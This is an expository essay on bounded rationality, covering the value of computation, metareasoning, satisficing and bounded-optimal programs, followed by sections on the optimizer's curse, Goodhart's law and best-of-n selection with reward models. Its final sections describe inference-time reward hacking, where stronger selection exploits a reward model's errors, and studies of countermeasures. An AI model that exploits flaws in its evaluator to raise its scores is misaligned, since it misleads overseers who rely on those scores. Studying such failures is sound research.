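Trying the unknown arm lowers the expected payoff of the first round by 0.1. The information raises the expected payoff of the remaining nine rounds from 4.5 to 6.3, so it is worth 1.8. With one round left, the agent would have no use for the information and should play the safe arm. With two rounds left, trying the unknown arm is slightly better, with an expected payoff of 1.1 compared with 1 for the safe arm.

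A maximiser carries out the best plan here, which starts with the unknown arm. An observer who compared only the first round's payoffs would predict the wrong choice. The plan has a 60% chance of ending with 4.5, which is less than the safe arm would have yielded.

When there are several things to find out, the order matters too. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a robot that may dig at one of three sites. Site A has gold, worth 5, with probability 1/8. Site B has silver, worth 3, with probability 1/2, and site C has copper, worth 2, also with probability 1/2. Digging and finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. Without any tests, the robot should dig at B, for an expected utility of 1.5. Now suppose it has five units of time for tests, of which the silver test takes three and the others take two each. The gold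 test is right 14 times out of 15, and the other two are always right. The best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there is not. This raises the expected utility to about 2.28. Testing for gold after finding silver is worthwhile because a positive result would raise the probability of gold to 2/3. Digging at A would then have an expected utility of 3.33, more than the 3 from digging up the silver.

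### When more thought is worth its cost

Conitzer and Sandholm point out that the same model applies if the robot's "tests" are steps of calculation. Thinking also takes time and may change the agent's choice. The value of computation is how much further thinking is expected to improve the final choice, minus the utility lost by doing that thinking. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) notes that a computation can also be valuable because it makes later computations possible.

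Suppose an agent has worked out that plan A is worth 10. Plan B is worth either 5 or 13, and the agent considers these equally likely. An analysis costing 2 would settle the matter using only evidence the agent already has, so an ideal agent would know the answer at once. If our agent acts now, it chooses A, because B averages 9. If it does the analysis first, it will choose B when B turns out to be worth 13 and stay with A otherwise:

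0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.5

The expected gain from computing is 1.5, but computing reduces utility by 2. The value of computation is therefore −0.5, and the agent should act on A without computing further, even though it knows there is a 50% chance that B is the best plan in expectation. If B is the best plan, the inference fails because it relies on the assumption that evaluating plans doesn't reduce utility.

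If the analysis cost only 1, the agent should do it. But if B could be worth only 5 or 9.5, even a free analysis would bring no gain, because the agent would choose A whatever it learned. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built this idea into their theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. According to *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026), their 1991 work valued computation through the decisions that follow it. An agent that follows the theory treats each possible computation as an act and chooses among them by expected utility. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues note in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) that this is close to the theory of the value of information.

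Eric Horvitz applied similar reasoning to medical software in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013), a paper he first presented in 1987. He divides the value of a computation into two parts. The "object-related" part is what the computation contributes to the decision about the patient. The "inference-related" part covers drawbacks of the computation itself, such as delay or reasoning that a doctor cannot follow. In our example, these parts are 1.5 and −2. Horvitz allows that they may affect each other, so adding them is not always enough. He concludes that when delay is harmful, a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete probabilistic analysis, even for someone who fully accepts expected utility theory.

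### Simon's aspiration levels and Good's type II rationality

Herbert Simon's satisficing is a simpler way to limit thought. The agent sets an aspiration level, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it.

Suppose that the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that examining each option reduces the agent's final total by 2. If the best option so far is worth 80, the next has a 20% chance of beating it, by 10 on average. The expected gain from one more look is therefore 2, equal to the reduction, so 80 is the best aspiration level. An agent that uses it will examine five options on average and accept one worth 90 on average, for a net value of 80. Moe, by contrast, already knew all five offers for his house, so he had nothing to save by stopping at the fourth.

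In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian grant that theorists can calculate the best aspiration level for some problems. But they object that Simon's approach provided no general account of how to design an agent with limited resources, because the aspiration level was the only part of the design that could vary.

Satisficing has a logical advantage over maximising. An agent can tell whether an option is good enough by examining that option alone, but it can only establish that an option is best by comparing it with all the others (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015, *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*). Several processors can therefore look for a good-enough option in parallel, and any of them can stop the search when it finds one.

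In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good defined "type II rationality" as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality is maximising without counting those costs. A type I agent would find out what plan B is worth, and a type II agent would choose A. Good discussed chess programs, which work through possible continuations of the game. As Russell and Subramanian read him, a type II program with a time limit for each move would examine the continuations that lead it to the best move it can find in that time.

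### The regress of deciding how long to think

The agent also had to think to work out that analysing plan B was not worth the effort. If that thinking took effort too, the agent should have asked whether it was worthwhile, and answering that question takes more thought. The economist John Conlisk described this regress in 1996, in a passage that *Ties* (Weatherson, 2024) quotes. Let P be the original problem and F(P) the problem of solving P while taking into account the effort of deliberation. Solving F(P) also takes effort, which leads to F(F(P)), and so on without end.

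Ortega and colleagues state the objection in terms of utilities. An agent that subtracts a penalty C for the computation used to evaluate each plan maximises U − C instead of its utility U. But evaluating U − C takes further computation that the agent has not counted, and maximising U − C is typically harder than maximising U.

Conlisk thought that an agent could safely ignore the problems after the first few because they become so convoluted. Weatherson finds this unsatisfying, because a convoluted problem can still have serious consequences, and because F(F(P)) may be harder than P, so there is no obvious reason for the agent to stop there. He also observes that people have used the regress to support opposite conclusions. Before Conlisk's article, they usually used it to justify leaving deliberation costs out of economic models. Since then, they have more often used it to argue that deliberation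 costs are real and that the theory of optimisation therefore cannot describe rational agents.

Conitzer and Sandholm showed that planning one's thinking can be hard even at the first step of the regress. In one of their examples, a newspaper company has limited time to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows how much it would save by running its route-planning program on each city for any given time. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by dividing the time between the first two cities. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third. An extra hour can change the whole allocation because a program may save nothing until it has run for some time.

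Dividing time in this way is an NP-complete problem. No known method solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Choosing which of several options to evaluate first is at least as hard, even when evaluating an option takes a single step and its value can only be −1, 0 or 1.

Conitzer and Sandholm's third problem is to choose a series of tests that will identify the agent's situation. It is "PSPACE-hard", which puts it in a class that theorists believe to be harder still. In their example, a robot is at the edge of a gap that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and it will be destroyed if it guesses wrong. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors. If it has time for two, it should first drop something and listen for it to land. So an agent cannot find the best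 sequence simply by choosing each test as if it were the last.

These results concern the hardest cases. The newspaper's problem becomes easy if each additional hour on a city saves less than the one before. Conitzer and Sandholm say they do not intend their results as an argument against metareasoning, and chess programs have long used simple rules to limit how far they look ahead. But the results undermine the assumption that an agent that cannot find the best plan can still find the best way to look for one.

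### Choosing the program instead of the act

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking which program would be best for the agent's machine to run, rather than which act or series of thoughts is best. A designer could in principle answer this from outside, and the agent would only have to run the program.

Let M be the machine, L(M) the set of programs it can run, and E the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability p(e). Running program l on machine M in environment e produces a history of events with some utility U. The value of the program is the average of those utilities:

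V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) × U(history of l on M in e)

An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs a program l* for which

V(l*, M, E) = max V(l, M, E), taken over all l in L(M).

This formula needs no separate term for time spent thinking, because a program that thinks for too long produces a worse history, which has a lower value. There is also always a best program, unlike in the example of the wine that keeps improving. Russell and Subramanian's example is a computer with eight megabytes of memory. The number of different programs it can hold is enormous but finite, so at least one of them must have the highest expected score in tournament chess.

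No program on that computer always plays the best move. A program could search every continuation to the end of the game before moving, but it would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian call such a program "calculatively rational" because it would eventually return the right answer, though it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

They work out bounded-optimal programs for simpler machines. In one example, an agent must act by a deadline that is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten seconds, and a signal tells it when the deadline has arrived. It has three rules for choosing an act. The fast rule takes 2 seconds and produces an act worth 0.2 on average. The medium rule takes 5 seconds and produces one worth 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and produces one worth 0.7. The agent runs its rules one after another and, when the signal comes, performs the best act it has found so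 far. If it runs the fast rule and then the medium rule, there is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and a 30% chance that it comes later, so the program's value is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The same calculation gives the values of the other programs.

| Program | Value |
|---|---|
| Fast rule only | 0.16 |
| Medium rule only | 0.25 |
| Slow rule only | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium | 0.25 |
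| Fast, then slow | 0.21 |

The highest-value programs do not use the slow rule, although it gives the best answers. Adding it after the other two would change nothing, because it would never finish in time. If the agent knew the deadline was at 8 seconds, the best program would be the slow rule alone. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, it is always best to run the single highest-quality rule that can finish in time.

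A bounded-optimal agent can therefore perform acts that are not best given its evidence. Suppose it runs the fast and medium rules, and the deadline comes at 8 seconds. It performs an act with an expected value of 0.5, although the slow rule would have found one with an expected value of 0.7 from the same input. Unlike Jill, who could not have known that drug X was the cure, the agent already had the information it needed to choose better. A designer who knows the program can predict this mistake, but replacing the program with one that finds the slow rule's answer would lower the agent's average from 0.25 to 0.21.

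Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. They assumed a neural network reads more accurately if it runs for longer. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. When the next letter arrives early, such a sequence may use the answer of a quick, less accurate network, so some letters go to the wrong bin even though a slower network could have read the postcode from the same image.

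The utility function in this theory is that of whoever judges the design. Russell and Subramanian say that a program may represent it explicitly but does not have to. A bounded-optimal agent might never calculate an expected utility, in which case it is a maximiser only in the behavioural sense. To predict what the agent will do, an observer needs to know the utility function, the agent's machine, and the range of situations for which its program is best.

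The best program still has to be found, and for general deadlines, even putting the rules in the best order can take an impractical amount of work. Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know the best chess program for their small computer. They offer two ways to relax the demand for the best program. First, a designer can learn the rules and their qualities from experience. If each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within δ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2δ. The factor of 2 appears because the designer may overrate the chosen program and underrate the best one.

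The second way is to require only that a program match the best one when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor. In the deadline example, a program can prepare for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn without knowing which kind of deadline it faces. On a machine four times as fast, its answer is always at least as good as the fast-then-medium program's answer on the original machine.

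Weatherson gives a related reply to the regress. He holds that a rational agent must follow a procedure that is in fact the best solution to F(P), but need not work out that it is best or follow it for that reason. Any agent must follow some rules without first consulting another rule, so he sees no special problem in doing so here.

Weatherson defends treating F(P), rather than P, as the right problem. We judge people by expected rather than actual utility because their information is limited, and he argues that their limited ability to compute deserves the same treatment. He develops Conlisk's joke about Martian economists who assume that everyone knows all the observable facts but has limited powers of calculation. If someone proposed allowing for ignorance, these economists could object that an ignorant agent might also be ignorant about how to deal with its ignorance, and so on without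 end. Most defenders of expected utility would reject that argument, and Weatherson thinks they should reject the regress argument about computation for the same reason. His reply explains how an agent could be rational without completing an infinite series of calculations, but it does not help an agent choose which procedure to adopt.

### An agent that someone interrupts

Ortega and colleagues think that no agent can fully account for the resources its own thinking uses. They instead describe an agent that tries to maximise U, runs out of time unexpectedly, and has to act on the best plan it has found. To an outside observer, the agent seems to have deliberately balanced utility against the resources used in the search, though it never calculated them.

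To measure the effort of narrowing down plans, they imagine an agent that draws plans at random until it finds one in a target set. They assume that the effort depends only on the proportion of plans in the target, that it rises as the target gets smaller, and that the total effort is the sum of the effort at each stage of narrowing. Only a logarithm satisfies these conditions. Narrowing a million plans down to a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, and narrowing the thousand down to one takes another 10.

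The agent starts with a probability Q(x) of choosing each plan x, and deliberation changes it to P(x). Ortega and colleagues propose that a bounded agent maximises

Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The first term is expected utility and the second is the penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities. The number α measures how much deliberation the agent can do. In the solution, P(x) is proportional to Q(x) × e^(αU(x)), so better plans become more likely, but every plan with a positive starting probability keeps a positive probability.

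For example, if two plans worth 10 and 9 start out equally likely, an agent with α = 1 chooses the better plan 73% of the time. With α = 5, it does so more than 99% of the time. With α = 0, it does not deliberate and chooses each plan half the time. The model therefore gives only a probability that the agent will carry out the best plan, and that probability is higher when the plans differ more in value or the agent has more resources.

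The theory assumes that a single number can represent all the agent's limits, whether of time, memory or energy. This is convenient but may not fit an agent whose difficulties vary from problem to problem. For example, a chess player may see one winning move immediately and miss another that is worth just as much. As with a utility function alone, the formula predicts behaviour only if something other than that behaviour fixes Q, U and α.

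### Close calls

So far, the time and effort that thinking takes have explained why a rational agent might miss a better plan. Weatherson goes further and argues that in close calls, what to do is a different question from which option has the highest expected utility. His main example is a shopper called David, who needs a can of chickpeas. It is rational for him to take any can that is easy to reach and not obviously damaged, and he knows this. But the cans are almost never equal in expected utility. One may be slightly closer, and another may have a faded label, which makes it very slightly more likely to be old. If rationality required David to take the can with the highest expected utility, usually only one can would be permissible, and he would have no idea which.

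Trying to find it would also make him worse off. Suppose a spoiled can would cost David $100 and a faded label raises the chance of spoilage by one in a million. Avoiding the faded label is then worth a hundredth of a cent, which hardly justifies a glance at the other cans. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Weatherson thinks Knight's wording is close to incoherent, since rational conduct cannot also be irrational, but he agrees with the advice.

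The conclusion applies only when the differences are small or would take a lot of effort to discover. In another of his examples, a man can choose one of several banknotes, a few of which might be counterfeit. If they all look alike, he may take any of them. But if one is a new plastic note that nobody has learned to forge, he should take that one, because its advantage is obvious.

Weatherson discusses psychological studies in which people who try to maximise are less happy with their choices than people who settle for good enough. In one study of job seekers, the maximisers got higher salaries but were less satisfied with their jobs. He is cautious about this evidence because no such difference appeared when people were classified in another way, and because it does not show that a maximiser would become happier by changing methods.

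A defender of expected utility can reply that David does maximise it, provided we count "take a nearby can without comparing them" as an option and include the time and effort of comparing. Weatherson's solution to the regress is broadly similar, since on it agents should follow the procedure that is best once time and effort are counted. On this reply, David picks the best procedure but may not pick the best can. An observer who knew his utilities and had examined every can could correctly predict that he would take one without much thought, but would have no reason to expect him to take the best one.

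### How language models spend their reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes time and money. Recent experiments test how well they decide where to spend this effort. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at once, and had a single limit on the tokens (words or parts of words) it could use for the whole exam. It was told to maximise its total score, and could answer in any order and skip questions.

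The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used fewer tokens on the later ones. Point values had almost no effect. When Fan and colleagues compared the questions each model worked on with those that offered it the most points per token, the overlap was no greater than chance. About 32% of the tokens in these exams went to questions that the model also failed when given each one separately with a large budget. On the 20-question exams, every model scored lower than it did when the researchers divided the budget equally and gave it the questions one at a time.

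The order of the questions should not matter to an agent that can see the whole exam and wants the highest score. Yet when easy questions carried the most points, putting the hard ones first lowered the scores of the two strongest models tested, both versions of DeepSeek-V4, by 16 to 19 points on average. Instructions to plan ahead led most of the models to attempt more questions, but the models still did not favour those worth the most points. The other five were small, and none of the seven is among the leading models of late 2026, so stronger systems may do better.

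In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied a setting that lets users choose how much a model reasons. They tested eight newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on mathematics, science and programming tasks. Models usually solved more tasks at higher settings, but on tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. On tasks it could solve both ways, one version of GPT-5.6 took about four times as many steps without reasoning as with a little, and cost more than four times as much.

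On one set of 89 programming tasks, another version of GPT-5.6 solved 76 at its "high" effort setting and 73 at the next setting up. At the higher setting, it solved five tasks that it had failed at "high" and failed eight that it had solved. This is weak evidence that extra thought did harm, because Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and in a separate test with four runs such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

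When the models chose their own effort level from the task description, they did not consistently do better than a random choice. It worked better to start with the lowest effort and try again with the highest only if a check showed that the first answer was wrong. On the 89 programming tasks, this simple rule raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 76.1% to 83.0% and cut the cost by 8.7%, compared with always using the highest effort. However, the rule benefits from a second attempt, and it needs a reliable way to check answers, which many real tasks lack.

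Other researchers are trying to build systems that can judge how much reasoning is worthwhile. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of metareasoning, since further reasoning is worthwhile only while its expected benefit outweighs the resources it uses, and proposes a separate controller to regulate it. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how much computation a problem would need and to decide whether to attempt it. This improved scores when computation was tightly limited. On one mathematics test, they were about five times those of the best competing method on the same underlying model.

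*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that an agent that explicitly decides what to work on next did better in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three leading models. The agent also used more of its budget, so some of the improvement may have come from doing more work rather than choosing it better.

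## Why the highest-scoring plan tends to be overrated

An agent that cannot work out every plan's expected utility has to choose using estimates. Even if each plan's estimate contains errors that would average out to zero over many repeated evaluations, the plan with the highest score still tends to be worth less than its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it can be substantial. They thought it might be one reason decision makers are sceptical of the analyses they receive.

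### Where the overestimate comes from

Let a plan's true value be the expected utility that an ideal agent would calculate for it from the same evidence. Write μ for true values and v for scores. Let k be the plan with the top score and m the plan with the highest true value. The proof in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) needs only two comparisons. Since k has the top score, v_k is at least as high as v_m. Since m is really the best, μ_m is at least as high as μ_k. It follows that

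μ_k − v_k ≤ μ_m − v_m

The scores don't affect which plan is m, so m's score is right on average and the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the chosen plan's value minus its score, must therefore average zero or less. It averages exactly zero only if the agent always picks m.

Suppose every plan has a true value of 0, and the errors in the agent's estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The agent then picks the plan with the largest upward error.

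| Number of plans | Average overestimate of the top-scoring plan |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

These figures grow slowly with the number of plans n and never exceed √(2 ln n). If the errors were twice as large, the figures would double.

Real plans differ in value, which makes the effect smaller. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with the same kind of error and with true values a fixed distance apart. A mistake in the simulation made the overestimates reported in their article too low, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures.

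| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average overestimate (corrected) | Average overestimate (2006 article) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The top plan's score is about right when the gaps in value between plans are large, because the best plan usually wins without an upward error. If the gaps are small, the plan that ranks first usually does so partly because its score is too high.

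### When correcting the scores changes the choice

An agent can overrate its chosen plan and still have chosen well. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate, not in bad decisions. Suppose the true values of ten plans have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the errors in their scores also have a variance of 1. The top score will average 2.18, but the plan with that score will be worth only 1.09 on average. That is still much better than a random pick, which would average 0, and no other way of using the scores would do better. The plan that is really best would average 1.54, but the agent cannot tell which one it is.

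Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the corrected score is

prior mean + w × (score − prior mean), where w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The prior mean is the average true value of plans of this kind, and the prior variance measures how much their true values differ. Statisticians call the correction "shrinkage" because it pulls every score towards the prior mean. For the ten plans above, w is one half, so the correction halves every score. The plans keep their order, so the agent's choice stays the same. This is true whenever all the plans have the same prior and the same error variance.

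If the evaluator judges some plans less accurately than others, the order of the plans can change. Suppose the plans' true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the agent has estimated plan A roughly and plan B more carefully.

| Plan | Score | Error variance | w | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 4/16 | 2.5 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4/8 | 3 |

Plan B has the higher expected utility, even though plan A has the higher score. Plan A would have the higher expected utility only if its error variance were below about 9.3.

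A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the same point with ten boxes of gold coins. Each label shows the number of coins in the box plus a random error. One label has no error and reads 50. The other nine have errors of up to 19 in either direction, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

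A plan's corrected score is the average true value of all the plans that would look the same to the agent. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing by corrected scores removes the average disappointment and never lowers the average true value of the choice. So the agent can pick the plan with the highest corrected score without introducing further bias, and no other choice has a higher average true value given the scores.

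A maximiser in the strict sense therefore avoids the curse. Its expected utilities account for how unreliable the scores are, so it carries out plan B. An agent that acts on the raw scores carries out plan A, so an observer who expects it to choose the plan with the highest expected utility will be wrong.

### What happens when the agent misjudges the errors

These guarantees hold only if the agent has the right prior and the right error variances. Suppose it wrongly believes that true values have a variance of 36 instead of 4. It will then correct plan A's score to 7.5 and plan B's to 5.4, so it will choose A and get 2.5 on average instead of the 7.5 it expects. Underestimating A's error variance can have the same effect. If the agent thinks this variance is 4, it corrects A's score to 5 and again prefers A. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that people's priors are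 usually too wide, because they reflect ignorance, so some of the bias tends to remain after correction.

A wide search makes such mistakes more serious. Suppose true values and ordinary errors both have a variance of 4, and the agent knows this. But one plan in 10,000 triggers a flaw in the evaluator and gets a score of 30 whatever its true value. The agent doesn't know about the flaw, so it applies its usual correction and lowers the score to 15, which is still far more than any ordinary plan is likely to get. The table shows the results as the agent evaluates more plans and picks the one with the highest corrected score.

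| Plans evaluated | Chance that none triggers the flaw | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | less than 0.01% | about 0 |

With 100,000 plans to choose from, the agent expects 15 and does no better than picking at random. A test of the evaluator on 100 plans would probably miss the flaw, which would hardly affect measures of the evaluator's average accuracy.

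An agent that allowed for such flaws would avoid this mistake. Because ordinary errors almost never produce a score of 30, it would conclude that the evaluator had malfunctioned and value the plan at about 0. However, an agent might not make that allowance unprompted.

### Light and heavy tails

Normally distributed errors have "light tails", meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. With "heavy-tailed" errors, very large ones are still uncommon, but far more common than under a normal distribution. This difference largely determines whether an agent benefits from searching more plans or demanding a higher score.

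Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which raising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the distribution of large errors determines which form applies.

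Suppose a plan's true value is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the evaluator adds an error to it. An agent that sees a score of 10 must judge whether it comes from a plan worth 1 with an error of 9 or a plan worth 0 with an error of 10. The table gives the plan's expected true value for three kinds of error. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. Under the Laplace distribution, errors become about 2.7 times rarer with each additional unit of size. In the heavy-tailed case, the probability of a large error falls with the fourth power of its size.

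| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

If errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than one of 9, so a plan that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, a score of 100 is no better evidence than a score of 3. In the heavy-tailed case, an error of 100 is only about 4% less likely than one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence about the plan, while a score of 3 is quite informative.

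*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for true values with an upper limit and errors independent of them. As selection gets stricter, the true value of the chosen option approaches the maximum if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they are Laplace, and returns to the overall average if they are heavy-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider true values without an upper limit. In one of their models, an agent takes any plan whose score is above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have light enough tails, expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have heavy tails and true values have much lighter ones, expected true value instead falls back to that of a random plan as the threshold rises, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart".

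An extreme score most likely comes from a high true value combined with a large upward error if errors are light-tailed, but from a very large error alone if they are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and errors follow the fourth-power law. A score of 10 is about 17,000 times more likely to come from a plan worth 0 with an error of 10 than from a plan worth 5 with an error of 5.

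These results depend heavily on errors being independent of a plan's true value, and real evaluators probably violate that assumption. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, every error is normally distributed and every score is right on average, but the evaluator judges very good and very bad plans exactly and makes errors only on middling ones. Scores above a certain level then come almost entirely from middling plans, so the benefit of selection disappears even though the errors have light tails. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors are largest for bad plans, hard enough selection does worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations, an evaluator failed in this way despite a rank accuracy of 0.83, which is roughly the share of pairs it ordered correctly.

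Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when true value and error are both normal but correlated. If true value has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected true value behind a very high score is about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × score

When c is 0, this is the shrinkage formula. Their result assumes that true values vary more than errors, which makes the fraction positive. With plan A's figures, a = 4 and b = 12, the errors vary more than the true values. If c were −5, the fraction would be −1/6, and higher scores would indicate worse plans.

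They also give an example in which the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger when the true value is low. Selecting harder then drives the true value of the chosen plan down to its minimum. The decline is faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because a large error is then stronger evidence that the plan is bad.

### Picking the best of n answers

Language models provide a direct test. In "best-of-n" selection, a model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user gets the top-scoring answer. The scoring model, or reward model, has usually learned to imitate human judgements of quality. Raising n selects more strongly for high scores without changing either model, so any decline in quality must come from the selection. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the score distribution, as Gui and colleagues point out, and average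 measures of the reward model's accuracy hardly reflect how it performs there.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a small version of Llama to write up to 512 answers to each question. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the share of selected answers that were correct peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per question. On BigBench-Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks, the share fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

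Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found a similar rise and fall in some of their experiments, but in others selection made answers worse from the start. They trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for the truth, and had each score 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. They argue that true quality can change direction only once as n increases. Gui and colleagues prove a looser limit, which allows as many turns as there are in the curve relating an answer's rank to its average quality.

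Other evidence suggests that such failures are uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, all on a programming test, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average. One of these six reward models did best when choosing from two answers and was 5.9 percentage points worse when choosing from 32. Three others got worse with every increase in the number of answers, losing 7.6 to 17.1 points in total. There were no such cases on the other four tasks, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions. However, these results do not show whether such failures would still be uncommon with 32,000 answers.

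Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two reward models' scores. On 16,000 passages written by a language model, one reward model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search for text with extreme scores found none that scored more than about two points above the average. This suggests that the errors have light tails, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. If so, heavy tails cannot explain why quality declines in other experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that the errors depend on true quality, so that the answers with the largest upward errors tend to be bad.

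A better selection method can avoid some of these losses, but not all. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a certain point. They also prove a limit on every selection method, however much computation it uses. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on typical answers, and let C measure how much more a better policy favours certain answers than the original model does. Any method will, in some cases, fall short of that better policy by at least ¼√(C × ε²). With C = 16 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.1 on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1.

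### Shrinkage and second opinions

Shrinkage is the only usual remedy that aims to maximise expected utility. It needs a prior and an error variance for each plan, which an agent can sometimes estimate from data. For example, if the scores of many plans have a variance of 8, repeated evaluations of the same plan show an error variance of 4, and errors are independent of true value, then the true values have a variance of about 4. But an agent can learn little from ordinary scores about flaws that affect one plan in 10,000.

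One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the corrected scores are also estimates, so the same problem should arise again. It does not if the prior and error variances are right, because the corrected scores then already take into account all the information in the raw scores. Otherwise, the agent will again favour plans that it overrates.

The agent could instead evaluate every plan twice, choosing by one set of scores and using the other to estimate what the chosen plan is worth. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that this method removes the average disappointment if the two sets of errors are independent. The method requires no prior, but the agent chooses using only part of its information. It also does not protect against a flaw that affects both sets of scores.

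### Pessimistic scoring

A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score:

pessimistic score = score − λ × uncertainty

Suppose the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the error, which is about 3.5 for plan A and 2 for plan B. With λ = 1, A gets about 6.5 and B gets 4, so the penalty is too small to stop the agent from mistakenly choosing A. The agent switches to B only when λ is above about 2.7. With λ = 3, B's pessimistic score is 0, so the agent would reject B for a plan known to be worth 1, although B's expected utility is 3. Too large a penalty therefore makes the agent reject good plans that it is unsure about.

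The uncertainty is hard to measure. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they use its prediction error as the penalty. Computing the penalty takes about as much work as scoring the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model's score | Score minus penalty | Smallest penalty only |
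|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests, even though Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on answers to GSM8K questions. But on the other two tests, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's scores. The reward model was weak, so its scores may have done more harm than good on those two tests.

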